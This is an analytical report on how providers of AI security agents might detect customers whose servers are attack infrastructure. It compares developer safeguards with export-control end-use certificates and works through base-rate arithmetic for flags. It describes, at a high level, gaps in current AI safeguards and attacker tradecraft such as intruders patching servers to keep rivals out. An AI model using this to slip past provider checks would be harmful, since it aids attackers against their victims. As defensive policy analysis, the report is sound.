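# End-use verification for AI agents providing security services

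## Protecting a customer's systems without knowing what they are for

End-use verification means checking, before or after supply, that the real user and use of a product or service match what the buyer declared. Governments have long done this for exports such as machine tools and vacuum pumps, which can be used in a food factory or a weapons programme. Security agents are AI systems that carry out security work on a customer's computers with some autonomy. They now raise the same problem, because people who attack other people's computers also have computers of their own that need this work.

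An agent can help an attacker by doing good security work for a customer who has told it no lies. For example, a customer rents a server from a hosting company and gives an agent access to it, with instructions to install the missing security updates, restrict logins to two accounts and keep the machine online. The machine is a command-and control server, which an attacker uses to send instructions to several hundred computers they have broken into. The agent updates an old version of the web server software, replaces password logins with cryptographic keys, and sets up a monitor that restarts anything that crashes. Security workers call this hardening, which means any change that makes a system more difficult to break into, disrupt or take down. The agent would do the same work on a dentist's booking site.

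*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) places command and control sixth of seven steps in an attack, after the attacker has installed malicious software on the victims' machines and before the attacker carries out the attack's goal. A command-and-control server is part of the attack infrastructure, the servers, domains and accounts that an attacker needs to operate. Taking the server down cuts the attacker off from machines already compromised, which is why police and security researchers go after such servers and why an attacker wants one well maintained.

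### What security agents do now

In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that defenders were not yet widely using AI to rank and fix vulnerabilities. Several companies now offer products for this. OpenAI presented one, Daybreak Defense Factory, on 12 November 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026), it analyses vulnerabilities and prepares fixes that developers can examine, test and adjust before adopting them. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the underlying idea as a continuous operation in which agents use the security and engineering tools a company already has and investigate each finding in an isolated environment.

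Anthropic's counterpart is Claude Security. The model scans a code repository selected by the user and reports each finding with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. The user can open a coding agent to make the change, but a human must approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Installing a patch often requires a restart, which customers put off. OpenAI and Cisco have released an open-source tool called Shirudo to protect machines until then. It uses AI to write small shields that run inside the Linux operating system and each block a particular exploit without downtime, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). Kovacs (2026) cautions in *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux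 Systems* that the tool is not ready for production use.

The job on the rented server goes somewhat further than Defense Factory and Claude Security, which mostly work on source code and leave the final step to a person. Other vendors' products are getting closer to doing this job. In May 2026, the startup Cogent Security launched a feature called Autonomous Remediation. SiliconANGLE's *Cogent Security launches autonomous vulnerability response tools as AI-assisted exploits outpace scanners* (2026) presents it as a way to shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and a confirmed fix. An ordinary coding agent with command-line access to a server could also do most of the job.

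Human approval adds very little protection here, because the person who approves the patch works for the customer and checks that the fix is correct and breaks nothing. In the case of the rented server, the attacker is the one who approves the patch.

### Identity, authority and end use

Identity, authority and end use are easy to confuse in a job like this. Identity is who the customer is, authority is whether that customer may order work on that system, and end use is what the system does, and to whom, once the agent has finished with it.

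The companies that develop the underlying models mainly check identity and authority. OpenAI wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that wider access to its cyber capabilities depends on stronger confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. That list doesn't include the purpose of the customer's own systems, although OpenAI also wants better misuse monitoring and tighter scoping of approved uses, either of which could in principle cover it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the safeguards on its models for vetted security professionals, requires in-house red teams (staff who attack their own organisation's systems to test them) to confirm that someone "with authority over the systems" approves each test in advance. Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated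 malicious intent, but the customer with the rented server states none.

That customer would pass a check on authority by answering every question truthfully, including whether the server is theirs. The attacker pays the hosting bill, holds the administrator's credentials and can produce an invoice. The hosting company owns the hardware, and its terms very probably forbid running attacks from it, but those terms only restrict how the customer uses the server. The customer is still the right person to approve a software update.

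Authority has probably become so central because developers worked out their rules with offensive testing in mind, where authority nearly settles whether a job is acceptable. A penetration test is a simulated attack on a system to find its weaknesses. It uses the same technical steps as a crime, but the person at risk is the target's owner, whose consent makes the difference. With protective work, the people at risk are the owners of the several hundred compromised machines. They are not party to the job, and the server owner cannot consent for them.

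The controls on the agents themselves have the same gap. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained its security model to stay within authorised scope. Le Monde Informatique reports that OpenAI's penetration-testing product relies on a component called Guardian to check the agents' field of action. These are sensible measures against an agent that strays into a stranger's network, but the agent on the rented server touches only the machine the customer named, and the harm comes from doing that authorised work properly.

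Checking a customer's authority over a server is still useful, even when the server is attack infrastructure. Some attackers run their control servers on hijacked machines, and an agent that hardened one would lock out the real owner. A check that required more than a ticked box, such as proof through the hosting account, might expose the hijacking. Checking identity also has some value, because a customer who has shown a passport has more to lose if the server is later found to be used for attacks. It cannot reveal what the server is for, since a registered company with a real director can run attack infrastructure and an anonymous hobbyist can run a harmless forum.

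### Helping an attack and protecting an attacker

Most safeguards for AI in security are designed to stop users who want help against a third party, such as writing an exploit, stealing credentials or planting malware. The activities OpenAI still blocks for vetted users are of this kind, and include exploiting third-party systems. Updating a web server and closing a login port are not on OpenAI's list.

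Securing an attacker's servers still helps the attacker. Investigators get into these servers much as attackers get into other people's, through unpatched software and weak logins. Once inside, they can identify victims, copy decryption keys, or shut the operation down. In February 2024, an international police operation seized servers belonging to LockBit, then one of the most active ransomware groups. The group's administrator later blamed his own failure to update PHP, the programming language behind its websites. His account may be unreliable, but if it is roughly right, a routine patch that any security agent would apply would have kept the police out for longer, and more victims would have paid ransoms.

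Anthropic argues that products are riskiest when users have direct access to a model and can steer it towards harm, and much less risky when users receive only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert. This seems right for exploit-writing, because a customer who can obtain only patches cannot easily obtain an attack. But the customer with the rented server wants the patch itself, so limiting the output to defensive results does not reduce the risk of helping that customer.

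It is hard to say in general how much an agent helps attackers by patching their servers, but attackers have already put agents to work on their own machines. The added help may be small, since Linux distributions already give security updates to anyone who asks, including people running attack servers, and nobody thinks they should stop. Patching known flaws is also the sort of everyday work for which Anthropic requires no special verification. But an update only helps someone who installs it, and the LockBit story suggests that even successful criminals neglect to. An agent can install updates every night for little money. Unlike a download server, it also logs in, reads configuration files and sees running programs, so it may come across evidence of what the machine does, which bears on responsibility.

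### Customers who do not know the answer

So far the customer has been the attacker. Suppose instead that the customer is a two-person firm that maintains servers for forty clients, and one client rents out server space to people the firm has never met. The firm asks an agent to harden all the clients' machines, one of which is the command-and-control server discussed earlier. The firm believes it is protecting small businesses, so it would pass any test of sincerity.

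Vendors are courting this sort of customer. In August 2026 the software company Harness announced a set of agents for sorting and fixing vulnerabilities. Channel Insider's *Harness Unveils AI Agents to Move Vulnerabilities From Detection to Deployment* (2026) noted that the agents could help managed service providers, firms that run other companies' technology, with their customers' backlogs. Model developers are also adding intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that security partners would build its models into their products and services. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, in which the final user works through the partner's interface and never deals with the model directly. The chain may then run from the developer to a provider (the company that supplies the agent's security work), a contractor, the contractor's client and finally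 the client's tenant, who uses the server. The tenant is the end user, but the developer may know nobody beyond the provider.

The server does the same damage whether the customer is an attacker or a contractor who does not know what it is for, but asking about it is more useful with the contractor. An attacker expects the question and has an answer ready, so the answer is weak evidence and the provider has to examine the system itself. A contractor who does not know can find out, and has a business to protect, so asking "Whose machine is this, and what runs on it?" may be the easiest useful step an agent can take. Some contractors will prefer not to find out, and they are harder to classify because they can truthfully say they do not know while deliberately avoiding the answer.

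### What export control has to offer

Export control is the older attempt at the same task. Many goods are dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses, or in export law both civilian and military ones. A government that wants its manufacturers to sell vacuum pumps abroad, but does not want the pumps to end up in a uranium enrichment plant, has to learn about buyers it cannot see. Exporters collect signed statements about who will use the goods and for what, and they watch for suspicious circumstances. Officials sometimes visit the buyer. The central worry is diversion, in which goods pass to a user or a use other than the declared one, often through a middleman who may or may not know. Ownership gets little attention as proof of innocence, because the buyer of a pump will own it whatever its use.

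An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* already reflected some of this thinking. Its factors for deciding who gets access included the risk that advanced capabilities "could be diverted" and who the work is ultimately for, with extra caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also described managed services as work on systems "the customer owns or operates", which is the ownership test again. The diversion factor guards against the model's abilities reaching the wrong people, but the attacker renting the server gets only the finished work, not those abilities.

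Both fields also face the same two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a legitimate customer or request that a check wrongly flags as harmful. A false negative is a harmful one that the check lets through. The balance between them depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all customers or requests that are harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one customer in a thousand runs attack infrastructure and that a check wrongly flags one honest customer in a hundred. The provider will then flag about ten honest customers for every attacker it could catch. If the provider turns those ten away, their servers stay unpatched, which makes them good targets for attackers to hijack and use as attack infrastructure.

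The comparison with exported goods is weakest at delivery. An exporter has most of its leverage before a vacuum pump crosses the border. An official who visits the buyer a year later can report what the pump is doing but cannot switch it off remotely. A security agent, however, returns whenever a new flaw appears, and on each visit it may see something that the first order form did not mention. Unlike the pump's seller, its provider can monitor use throughout the service and stop partway through. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its program at any time, and generally requires participants to let it retain data so that it can watch for misuse. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, reported that OpenAI's then-unnamed product for automated patching would also give the company more oversight of how customers use its models.

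Stopping the service has a limited effect because the patches already installed stay in place. But they protect the systems less as researchers discover new flaws, so an attacker who loses the service gradually loses that protection, unless another provider takes over.

In other respects the exporter has the easier job. An export licence can take weeks, and a refusal is backed by a government. An agent may finish hardening a server in minutes, and only a contract backs its refusal. A customer it turns away can rent another machine under another name the same afternoon. A server's purpose can also change while it stays in the same place. The attacker might order the hardening while the machine hosts an innocent website, then install the control software the next day.

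## Signs an agent can see on the job, and how much they prove

An agent that patches the rented server will see its running programs and configuration files, even if it isn't looking for signs of misuse. The provider also has the customer's billing details and the wording of the request. Any of this might suggest the machine is attack infrastructure, but almost all of it is also found among customers who have done nothing wrong.

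The signs fall into five groups: what the system stores, whom it communicates with, how the customer pays and identifies itself, what the customer asks for, and matches with outside threat intelligence (lists of addresses, domains and files that security companies associate with attacks). Export regulators publish lists of similar signs, which they call red flags, for sellers of goods.

### Attack tools on the machine

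A command-and-control server normally holds the program that sends instructions to compromised machines, some record of those machines, and often data taken from them. An agent needs permission to read files and list processes to see these. An administrator's login gives it that permission, but access to a code repository alone does not. Even an agent with full access may find nothing, because the software may be in a part of the system the job doesn't involve, on another machine for which this one only relays traffic, or not yet installed.

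Finding attack tools on a server does not prove that its owner is an attacker. In *Patching for persistence*, Johns, Brook and Edmonds describe intruders who broke into cloud servers through a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications. In one case they installed Sliver, a tool for controlling machines remotely, and changed the login settings to give themselves full administrator access. They also downloaded and installed the official fix for the ActiveMQ flaw, probably to keep rival attackers out and to avoid showing up in vulnerability scans. An agent sent to a server like this would find attack tools, a suspicious login setting and a recent patch that nobody could account for, even though the server's owner was the victim.

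That owner is the most important lookalike, because a provider that refuses the job leaves them with an intruder on the machine that they may not know about.

Other people keep attack tools on purpose. For *BotScan*, Alam, Jain and colleagues (2026) collected 1,842 malicious programs written for routers, cameras and similar devices, and ran each one for three hours in an isolated environment. They then sent copies of the programs' opening messages to addresses across the internet to see which addresses answered as control servers. To an agent patching the laboratory's machines, this research would look like a large malware collection in regular contact with live attack infrastructure.

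Authorised red teams are just as hard to tell apart from criminals, because both use the same products. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for simulating attacks, and criminals have long used pirated copies. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, says it was difficult to know which Cobalt Strike servers were running authorised tests. Fortra, which makes the tool, reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild fell by 80% in two years. If that is right, and licensed use held steady, a Cobalt Strike server is now more likely to belong to a legitimate tester than it used to be, so finding the tool's files on a server is weaker evidence of a crime.

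Some owners also set up decoy servers, or honeypots, to attract and study attackers. These servers accumulate malware and hostile traffic by design. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend public funding for decoys that specifically attract AI attackers, so security agents may encounter more decoys.

### Traffic, payment and identity

A control server receives regular messages from many machines that have nothing else in common. An agent can see this if it can read the list of open connections or the network logs. The hosting company is better placed, because it can watch for weeks, while the agent may be logged in for only ten minutes and will probably miss a good deal. Alam and colleagues probed 38 small blocks of addresses every two days for twenty days, and the median control server answered only one probe in ten. They do not know whether the silence was deliberate or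 the servers were busy. Probing from outside differs from looking at a machine from within, but the result suggests that a control server can appear idle most of the time.

Privacy services produce similar traffic. A virtual private network carries messages for strangers, and its operator may keep no record of who they are because customers pay for that privacy. Legitimate and harmful traffic sometimes pass through the same machines. According to *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners, most China-linked attackers now route their traffic through networks of hacked routers and other small devices, and some of these networks also carry legitimate customers' browsing.

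An example from the same advisory shows why a machine's link to an attack can't settle whether an agent should secure it. Attackers typically enter such a network through a rented virtual server, which sends their traffic through a chain of hacked devices. Hardening the rented server protects the attackers, but patching a hacked router may remove it from their network. The operators have to find new devices as owners patch or retire the old ones. A provider that refused to work on any machine connected with the network would help the attackers keep their routers.

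Payment and identity signs include a payment method that conceals the payer, a name that does not match the card, and many accounts opened together. The agent usually cannot see these because they are in the provider's billing system. If a contractor buys the service, the provider sees the contractor's ordinary company card and learns nothing about the client's tenant. Some people, such as members of a campaign group that fears its own government, also have good reasons to conceal who they are.

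The age of a customer's domain name is easier to check. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that at least five security engines had flagged between January and May 2026. The domains it classed as created by attackers had a median age of 60 days when first detected. But it classed almost every flagged domain more than three years old as a hijacked legitimate one, so the low median is partly a result of the method. A young domain may also belong to a legitimate new business.

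Good paperwork does little to prove that a client is legitimate. NCSC reports that Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese information security company, ran a network called Raptor Train, which infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. A company like that could pass most identity checks.

### The wording of the request

The provider always has the request, but people with opposite purposes send the same one. Schneider, in *Will agents hack everything?*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to collect the hundred most common passwords in a file and then run a script. The user might be about to break into something or might be a psychologist writing about passwords. Schneider works for a company that sells attack-simulation software and so has an interest in permissive models, but the example is still sound.

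Requests to harden a server reveal even less. The ActiveMQ intruders installed the genuine patch from its genuine source, as a conscientious administrator would. Johns and colleagues advise administrators to ask "who fixed it and why?" instead of only checking that the fix is there. Often nobody can answer, because patch management systems typically do not record who applied a patch, as a consultant at the security firm Black Duck told Alger (2025).

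A request can be easier to judge when the agent's purpose is known. Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft built a profile of what each of 35 agents was for and compared incoming requests with it (*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, 2026). Analysing a malicious instruction, for example, is normal for a security agent but strange for a travel-booking agent. With the profile, a classifier's score for sorting requests into four classes, from benign to malicious, rose from 45% to 79%. This does not help with the rented server, because patching a server is normal work for a security agent and the profile does not cover the customer's purpose.

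A provider could record what the customer says the machine is for and let the agent compare that with what it finds. If the customer says the machine runs a dental practice's booking site, but the agent finds no website and sees messages coming in from several hundred unrelated machines, the mismatch needs explaining. It would be a stronger sign than the request alone, although a dentist's hacked server could show the same mismatch.

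### Matches with outside threat intelligence

Looking up an address or domain requires no access to the customer's machine, so this sign is the easiest to collect, but coverage is incomplete. Alam and colleagues compared 382 live control servers from their scans with three well-known services. VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of many security vendors, missed 82 of them and URLhaus missed 115. IBM X-Force rated 302 as benign. All 382 belonged to networks of hacked household and office devices, so coverage of other kinds of attack may be better.

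Paying for threat intelligence may not solve this. *A different cup of TI?*, a 2020 study, compared two leading commercial vendors on 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. It found that, on average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of their entries overlapped, and that shared entries appeared on one vendor's list about a month after the other's. A clean result from one vendor is therefore weak evidence of what another would have found.

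A match can also mislead when many customers share an address. Mashood and Nabeel found that eight of the ten addresses hosting the most malicious domains belonged to Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of its customers' servers. Two of the addresses each served more than 230,000 malicious domains. Many legitimate sites also use Cloudflare's network.

A more serious problem is that a match can correctly identify a machine used in attacks when the customer is a victim whose site was hacked. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* counted 3,103,438 domains reported for phishing in the year to April 2026 and judged that attackers had registered 2,295,824 of them. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* treats a phishing domain as compromised whenever the consultancy has not determined that the registration was malicious, so the remaining 26% or so will include some doubtful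 cases. Mashood and Nabeel put the compromised share at 10.7% for malicious domains of all kinds. That figure may be too low, because their rule counts only old or popular domains as compromised and so attributes a young business's hacked site to an attacker. *INFERMAL* (2025) points out that common blocklists often don't distinguish compromised domains from those registered by attackers.

In some kinds of attack, most of the devices involved may belong to victims. Of the 382 control servers that Alam and colleagues found, 199 belonged to peer-to-peer networks, in which infected devices help to run the network. Most of those 199 are probably infected cameras or routers. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) advises companies that register or host domains to assess the registrant's intentions before acting, because the right response may depend on them. A security provider has even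 more reason to do this, because a victim needs its service.

### From a sign to a probability

How much a sign should change a provider's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful customers who show the sign divided by the share of legitimate customers who show it. If control software turned up on 80% of attack servers and 1% of other machines, the ratio would be 80. A request to install patches has a ratio close to 1, so it is almost worthless as evidence, even when the customer seems suspicious. Some legitimate customers, such as victims, laboratories and red teams, also show signs associated with attackers, which lowers the ratio for those signs.

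Multiplying the odds that a job is harmful before a check by the check's likelihood ratio gives the odds after a flag. In an invented example, a provider handles 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful, and its agents run a file check that looks for attack tools. The check flags 95% of the harmful jobs and 2% of the legitimate ones, so its likelihood ratio is 47.5. It flags 95 harmful jobs and 1,998 legitimate ones. Because harmful jobs are so rare, only 4.5% of the 2,093 flagged jobs are harmful. The odds were 1 to 999 before the check, and multiplying by 47.5 raises them to only about 1 to 21.

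*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about intrusion alarms. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions. For two-thirds of alarms to be genuine, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about one in 100,000 harmless records. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites similar real-world measurements from one large security operation, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

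Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems far more than missed attacks do. The same holds for the invented provider. If its file check caught every harmful job instead of 95%, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. If it still caught 95% but raised half as many false flags, that share would nearly double, to 8.7%.

By comparison, only five of the 97,907 jobs that pass are harmful, mostly because attackers are rare. A provider that trusted every customer without checking would be right 99.9% of the time.

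The base rate in the example is a guess. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* found that malicious actors bought at least 10% of the new domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. If 10% of the provider's jobs were harmful, the same file check would be right 84% of the time. The domain figure probably overstates the share of harmful customers, since one attacker may register hundreds of domains. But it suggests that a provider selling mainly to new, anonymous accounts should expect far more attackers than one selling to hospitals, and should interpret the same sign differently.

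### When two checks make the same mistake

Suppose the provider adds a network check for suspicious traffic, which catches 90% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones, and acts only when both checks flag a job. If the two checks are independent, the network check also flags about 85 of the 95 harmful jobs the first check flagged, and about 100 of the 1,998 legitimate ones. About 46% of these roughly 185 jobs are harmful, but the provider now misses about 15 harmful jobs instead of five.

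Independence here means that an honest customer who fails the file check is no more likely than any other honest customer to fail the network check. This assumption does not hold for the malware laboratory. It fails the file check because it stores malicious programs, and it fails the network check because it runs them and they try to contact their control servers. A hacked server also fails both checks. The network check is therefore least likely to clear the customers the provider most needs it to clear, the honest ones who failed the file check.

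Using a different AI model for each check may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models that judged which of two answers was better. Ten judges, built from five models with two prompt styles each, provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

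Those judges were marking text, not screening customers, so the figure of 7.7 cannot be applied directly here, though it gives a sense of scale. In the table, the number of harmful jobs caught by both checks stays at 85.5, and only how often both checks wrongly flag the same job changes.

| False flags from the two checks | Legitimate jobs flagged by both | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
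| Independent | 100 | 46% |
| Coincide 7.7 times as often | 769 | 10% |
| Network check repeats every false flag | 1,998 | 4% |

In the last row, the network check makes the provider's results worse, because it clears no legitimate customers and lets another nine or ten attackers through. A check that used different evidence, such as billing records, would probably be more independent. But it may well miss far more than 10% of attackers, because Integrity Technology Group presumably pays by company card, as the laboratory does.

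An agent could instead collect hundreds of weak signs and flag any customer who shows enough of them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that this would flag innocent people far more often than intuition suggests. Suppose there are 1,000 signs, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of showing each one. The chance that this person shows 15 particular signs is about 3 in 10^35, but the chance that they show at least 15 of the 1,000 is about 226 in a million.

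A rate of 226 in a million means about 23 false flags in 100,000 jobs, which is still excellent by the invented provider's standards. But the calculation assumes that every honest customer shows five signs by chance on average. For a customer whose ordinary work raises the average to ten, the probability of reaching 15 is about 8%. Red teams and malware researchers would average ten or more. Adding another 1,000 signs without raising the threshold would give every honest customer at least about an 8% chance of being flagged. Pollanen says more generally that such systems fail quite suddenly as data accumulates, and that they fail first for whichever group is most exposed to them.

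### What to do about a flag

A provider that acts on every flag will mostly harm honest customers, but ignoring flags makes the checks useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for intrusion alarms and proposes policies that include a waiting time. Waiting suits a security agent fairly well because its repeat visits show whether a sign persists. Short of cutting the customer off, the provider can also ask the customer about the sign, narrow the work, or pause it until a human reviews the case.

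Asking takes the least effort, and it helps most when the provider requests something an attacker would struggle to supply, such as confirmation from a red team's client. A statement like "We do security research" proves very little. The provider would do better to send its question to the contact details it recorded when the customer signed up than to leave it on the server or send it to whoever opened the session. The intruders in the ActiveMQ case had full administrator rights, so a message sent in either of those ways could have gone to them.

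Questioning a customer can warn an attacker, who may move the operation before investigators arrive. The risk comes from later, more pointed questions, since asking every customer at the start what a machine is for reveals no suspicion. Sometimes the warning is worth it, because an attacker who abandons a server has to spend time building another. But if the agent finds what looks like an attack in progress on several hundred machines, a human should decide whether to contact the customer at all.

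Narrowing the work means leaving out whatever mainly helps an attacker. On the rented server, the agent could skip the monitor that restarts crashed programs, because it would also restart the control software. The agent could also offer to remove the suspicious software before hardening the rest. A victim would welcome this, but an attacker would refuse because the server exists to run that software. A laboratory or a red team would also refuse, so a refusal proves nothing by itself, but they could explain why.

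That offer also matters because patching a victim's server while leaving the intruder's tools in place helps the intruder, just as the ActiveMQ intruders' own patching helped them. It keeps rivals out and lets the machine pass its next vulnerability scan. Carrying on as normal is therefore not a safe default, even when the customer is innocent. Removing the tools can destroy evidence that the victim or the police will need, so the agent should keep a copy and get the owner's consent first.

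Pausing for human review adds a person's judgement, but reviewers also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that experienced security analysts recognise about 85% to 90% of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. If reviewers did equally well on the 2,093 flags from the file check, they would uphold 81 to 86 of the harmful ones and 400 to 600 of the legitimate ones, so only 12% to 18% of the flags they upheld would be correct. If they reviewed the 185 flags from two independent checks instead, that share would be 71% to 79%. Both results assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the agent's, which is optimistic when reviewers and agent look at the same files.

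Review also takes time. At twenty minutes a flag, an invented but modest figure, 2,093 flags would take about 700 hours. Reviewers may stop taking them seriously well before the end. Axelsson found no experiments on computer security staff, but drew on research into operators of power stations and paper mills, which seemed to indicate that most people lose faith in an alarm if half its warnings are false. Even with two independent checks, only 46% of the flags would be correct. The server also stays unpatched during the review. Johns and colleagues cite a forecast, made nearly three years after the ActiveMQ flaw was disclosed, that put the chance of attackers exploiting it within the next thirty days at 94%. For a flaw like this, the agent should probably install the patch and let the reviewer decide about everything else.

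Refusing a job keeps the provider out of an attack, but it can also turn away honest customers. A provider that refused every job flagged by the file check would turn away 21 honest customers for each attacker. If it refused only jobs flagged by two independent checks, it would turn away a little over one. A victim who receives an unexplained refusal may conclude only that the service is unreliable. The refusal could at least mention that the machine shows signs of compromise and suggest an independent examination. This would give a victim vital information without telling an attacker anything they hadn't already guessed from the refusal.

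Reporting to the hosting company, a national response team or the police can do more than a refusal because others may have information the agent lacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that a single provider may lack the context to recognise a request as part of a larger operation. Model developers, cloud companies and network operators each see different signs, so their report proposes an exchange where these companies could share what they see. The report is about agents that carry out attacks, but its argument applies at least as strongly to hardening, where the provider may see one server out of dozens.

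The main objection to reporting is that it breaches confidentiality. Customers give a security provider deep access because they trust it to keep quiet, and 21 of every 22 reports based on the file check alone would be about an innocent customer. If honest customers come to expect this, some will stop using agents and leave their servers unpatched. Providers can answer part of this objection by stating in the contract what they will report and to whom, and by sending technical details, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, before they send a customer's name. Countries have different rules on when a company may or must disclose a customer's affairs, which is a good reason to have a person with legal advice, rather than the agent, decide whether to report.

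### Searching beyond the job

Agents could catch more attackers if providers told them to search every customer's files for signs of misuse, but the privacy objection is strong. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that even extremely accurate mass screening is bound to produce many false positives, which expose people to violations of their rights to privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and an effective judicial remedy. Travellers can hardly avoid the screening that paper discusses, whereas a business can choose another security provider. But the patients whose records are on the dentist's server did not choose the provider.

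One reply is to limit what the agent examines. While patching a server, the agent sees running programs, open ports and configuration files, and it can take account of those without opening databases or mailboxes. This is a better reply than saying that no human reads the files unless the agent flags something. In the invented example, reviewers would still look through 1,998 legitimate customers' systems, many of which hold other people's data.

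This limit would cause the agent to miss more harmful jobs, but might reduce accuracy less than it seems. A running control server is stronger evidence of an attack than a malware sample in a folder, which might belong to a researcher. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the narrower check caught only 70% of harmful jobs but wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate ones. It would raise about 570 flags, of which 12% would be right, compared with 4.5% for the full search. It would miss 30 attackers instead of five, but wrongly flag about 1,500 fewer honest customers. Which check is better depends on how much harm an agent's work adds to each attack.

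The travel study also argues that the public should know such systems' false positive rates. Security providers could publish theirs, which would reveal little to attackers. Telling a flagged customer which sign caused the flag is harder, because an honest customer needs that information to clear up the flag, but an attacker could use it to avoid the next one. The provider can partly avoid this problem by asking for evidence of what the machine is for, which a laboratory or a red team can supply without knowing what the agent saw.

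## End-use certificates and red flags in export law

An exporter of vacuum pumps, much like a security provider, must decide whether to accept a customer's account of what a purchase is for or check it. Governments have written rules about when exporters may rely on that account and when they must investigate further. Only inspection and enforcement records can show whether those rules work.

### What the buyer signs

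An end-use certificate is a signed statement that names the end user and the end use, often with a promise not to pass the goods on. There is no worldwide form, but the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls, lists what its members commonly ask for.

Suppose a fruit-juice company orders six vacuum pumps from abroad. Its end-use certificate would name the exporter, any middlemen and the juice company, with their addresses. It would describe the pumps and state their number, value, intended use and location. The company would promise not to use them for anything else, or in weapons of mass destruction, and not to re-export them without permission. It might also agree to send proof of delivery and to let officials visit. Someone with authority to bind the company would sign and date the certificate.

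For ordinary dual-use goods, the end user usually signs the certificate alone, but on the American form both the purchaser and the final recipient sign. They describe their business and tick a box to show whether they will use the goods themselves, build them into something else or resell them. They also promise to report any change in the facts or their intentions. For arms and some sensitive goods, the importing country's government also signs the certificate or issues it itself.

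A government certificate normally has a unique number, a stamp and an official's signature. The exporting country can compare these with specimens it holds, or have its embassy ask the ministry named on the certificate whether it issued it. For a private company's certificate, the exporter can look the company up in a business register and confirm that the signatory works there, preferably without using the telephone number printed on the certificate. These checks can expose a forgery, but they may not reveal that the signatory of a genuine certificate lied.

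The attacker with the rented server could sign a similar certificate in a few seconds, stating that the machine hosts an online shop and will not control other people's computers. A digital signature would prove only that the account holder made the statement. No ministry would vouch for a rented server, and although the hosting company could confirm who pays for it and whether anyone has complained, it probably could not confirm what the server is for.

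A certificate might still be worth asking for because it includes a promise to report changes. If an agent came back and found control software where the shop had been, that promise would give the provider a clear reason to stop work. A certificate would also help with the contractor who maintains forty clients' machines, because the contractor would have to ask who each end user is in order to name them.

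### What an exporter counts as knowing

Many American export rules apply only if the exporter knows certain facts about the end use. The legal definition of knowledge, which the law firm MassPoint PLLC quotes in its advice to banks, includes both certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts they had or deliberately avoided learning them. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, summarizes this standard as the question "What did you really think was happening?" The same standard has been part of America's foreign bribery law since 1988, where it covers companies that bribe through agents and don't ask where the money goes.

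The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that controls dual-use exports, explains how exporters should act under this standard in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. The document is Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter that sees no red flag may rely on what the customer says and generally has no duty to "go behind" it. An exporter that sees one must inquire and then reconsider everything it has learned. If the customer can explain the flag, the sale may proceed. If not, the exporter should abandon the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. An exporter that sells anyway risks being found to have had knowledge under the standard.

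Export law therefore sets a low threshold for asking questions and a high one for liability, which suits security work quite well. In the earlier invented example, a check for attack tools flagged 2,093 jobs, of which 4.5% were harmful. A 4.5% chance is not a high probability, so a flag alone would not mean that the provider knew its customer was an attacker, but it would be ample reason to ask a question.

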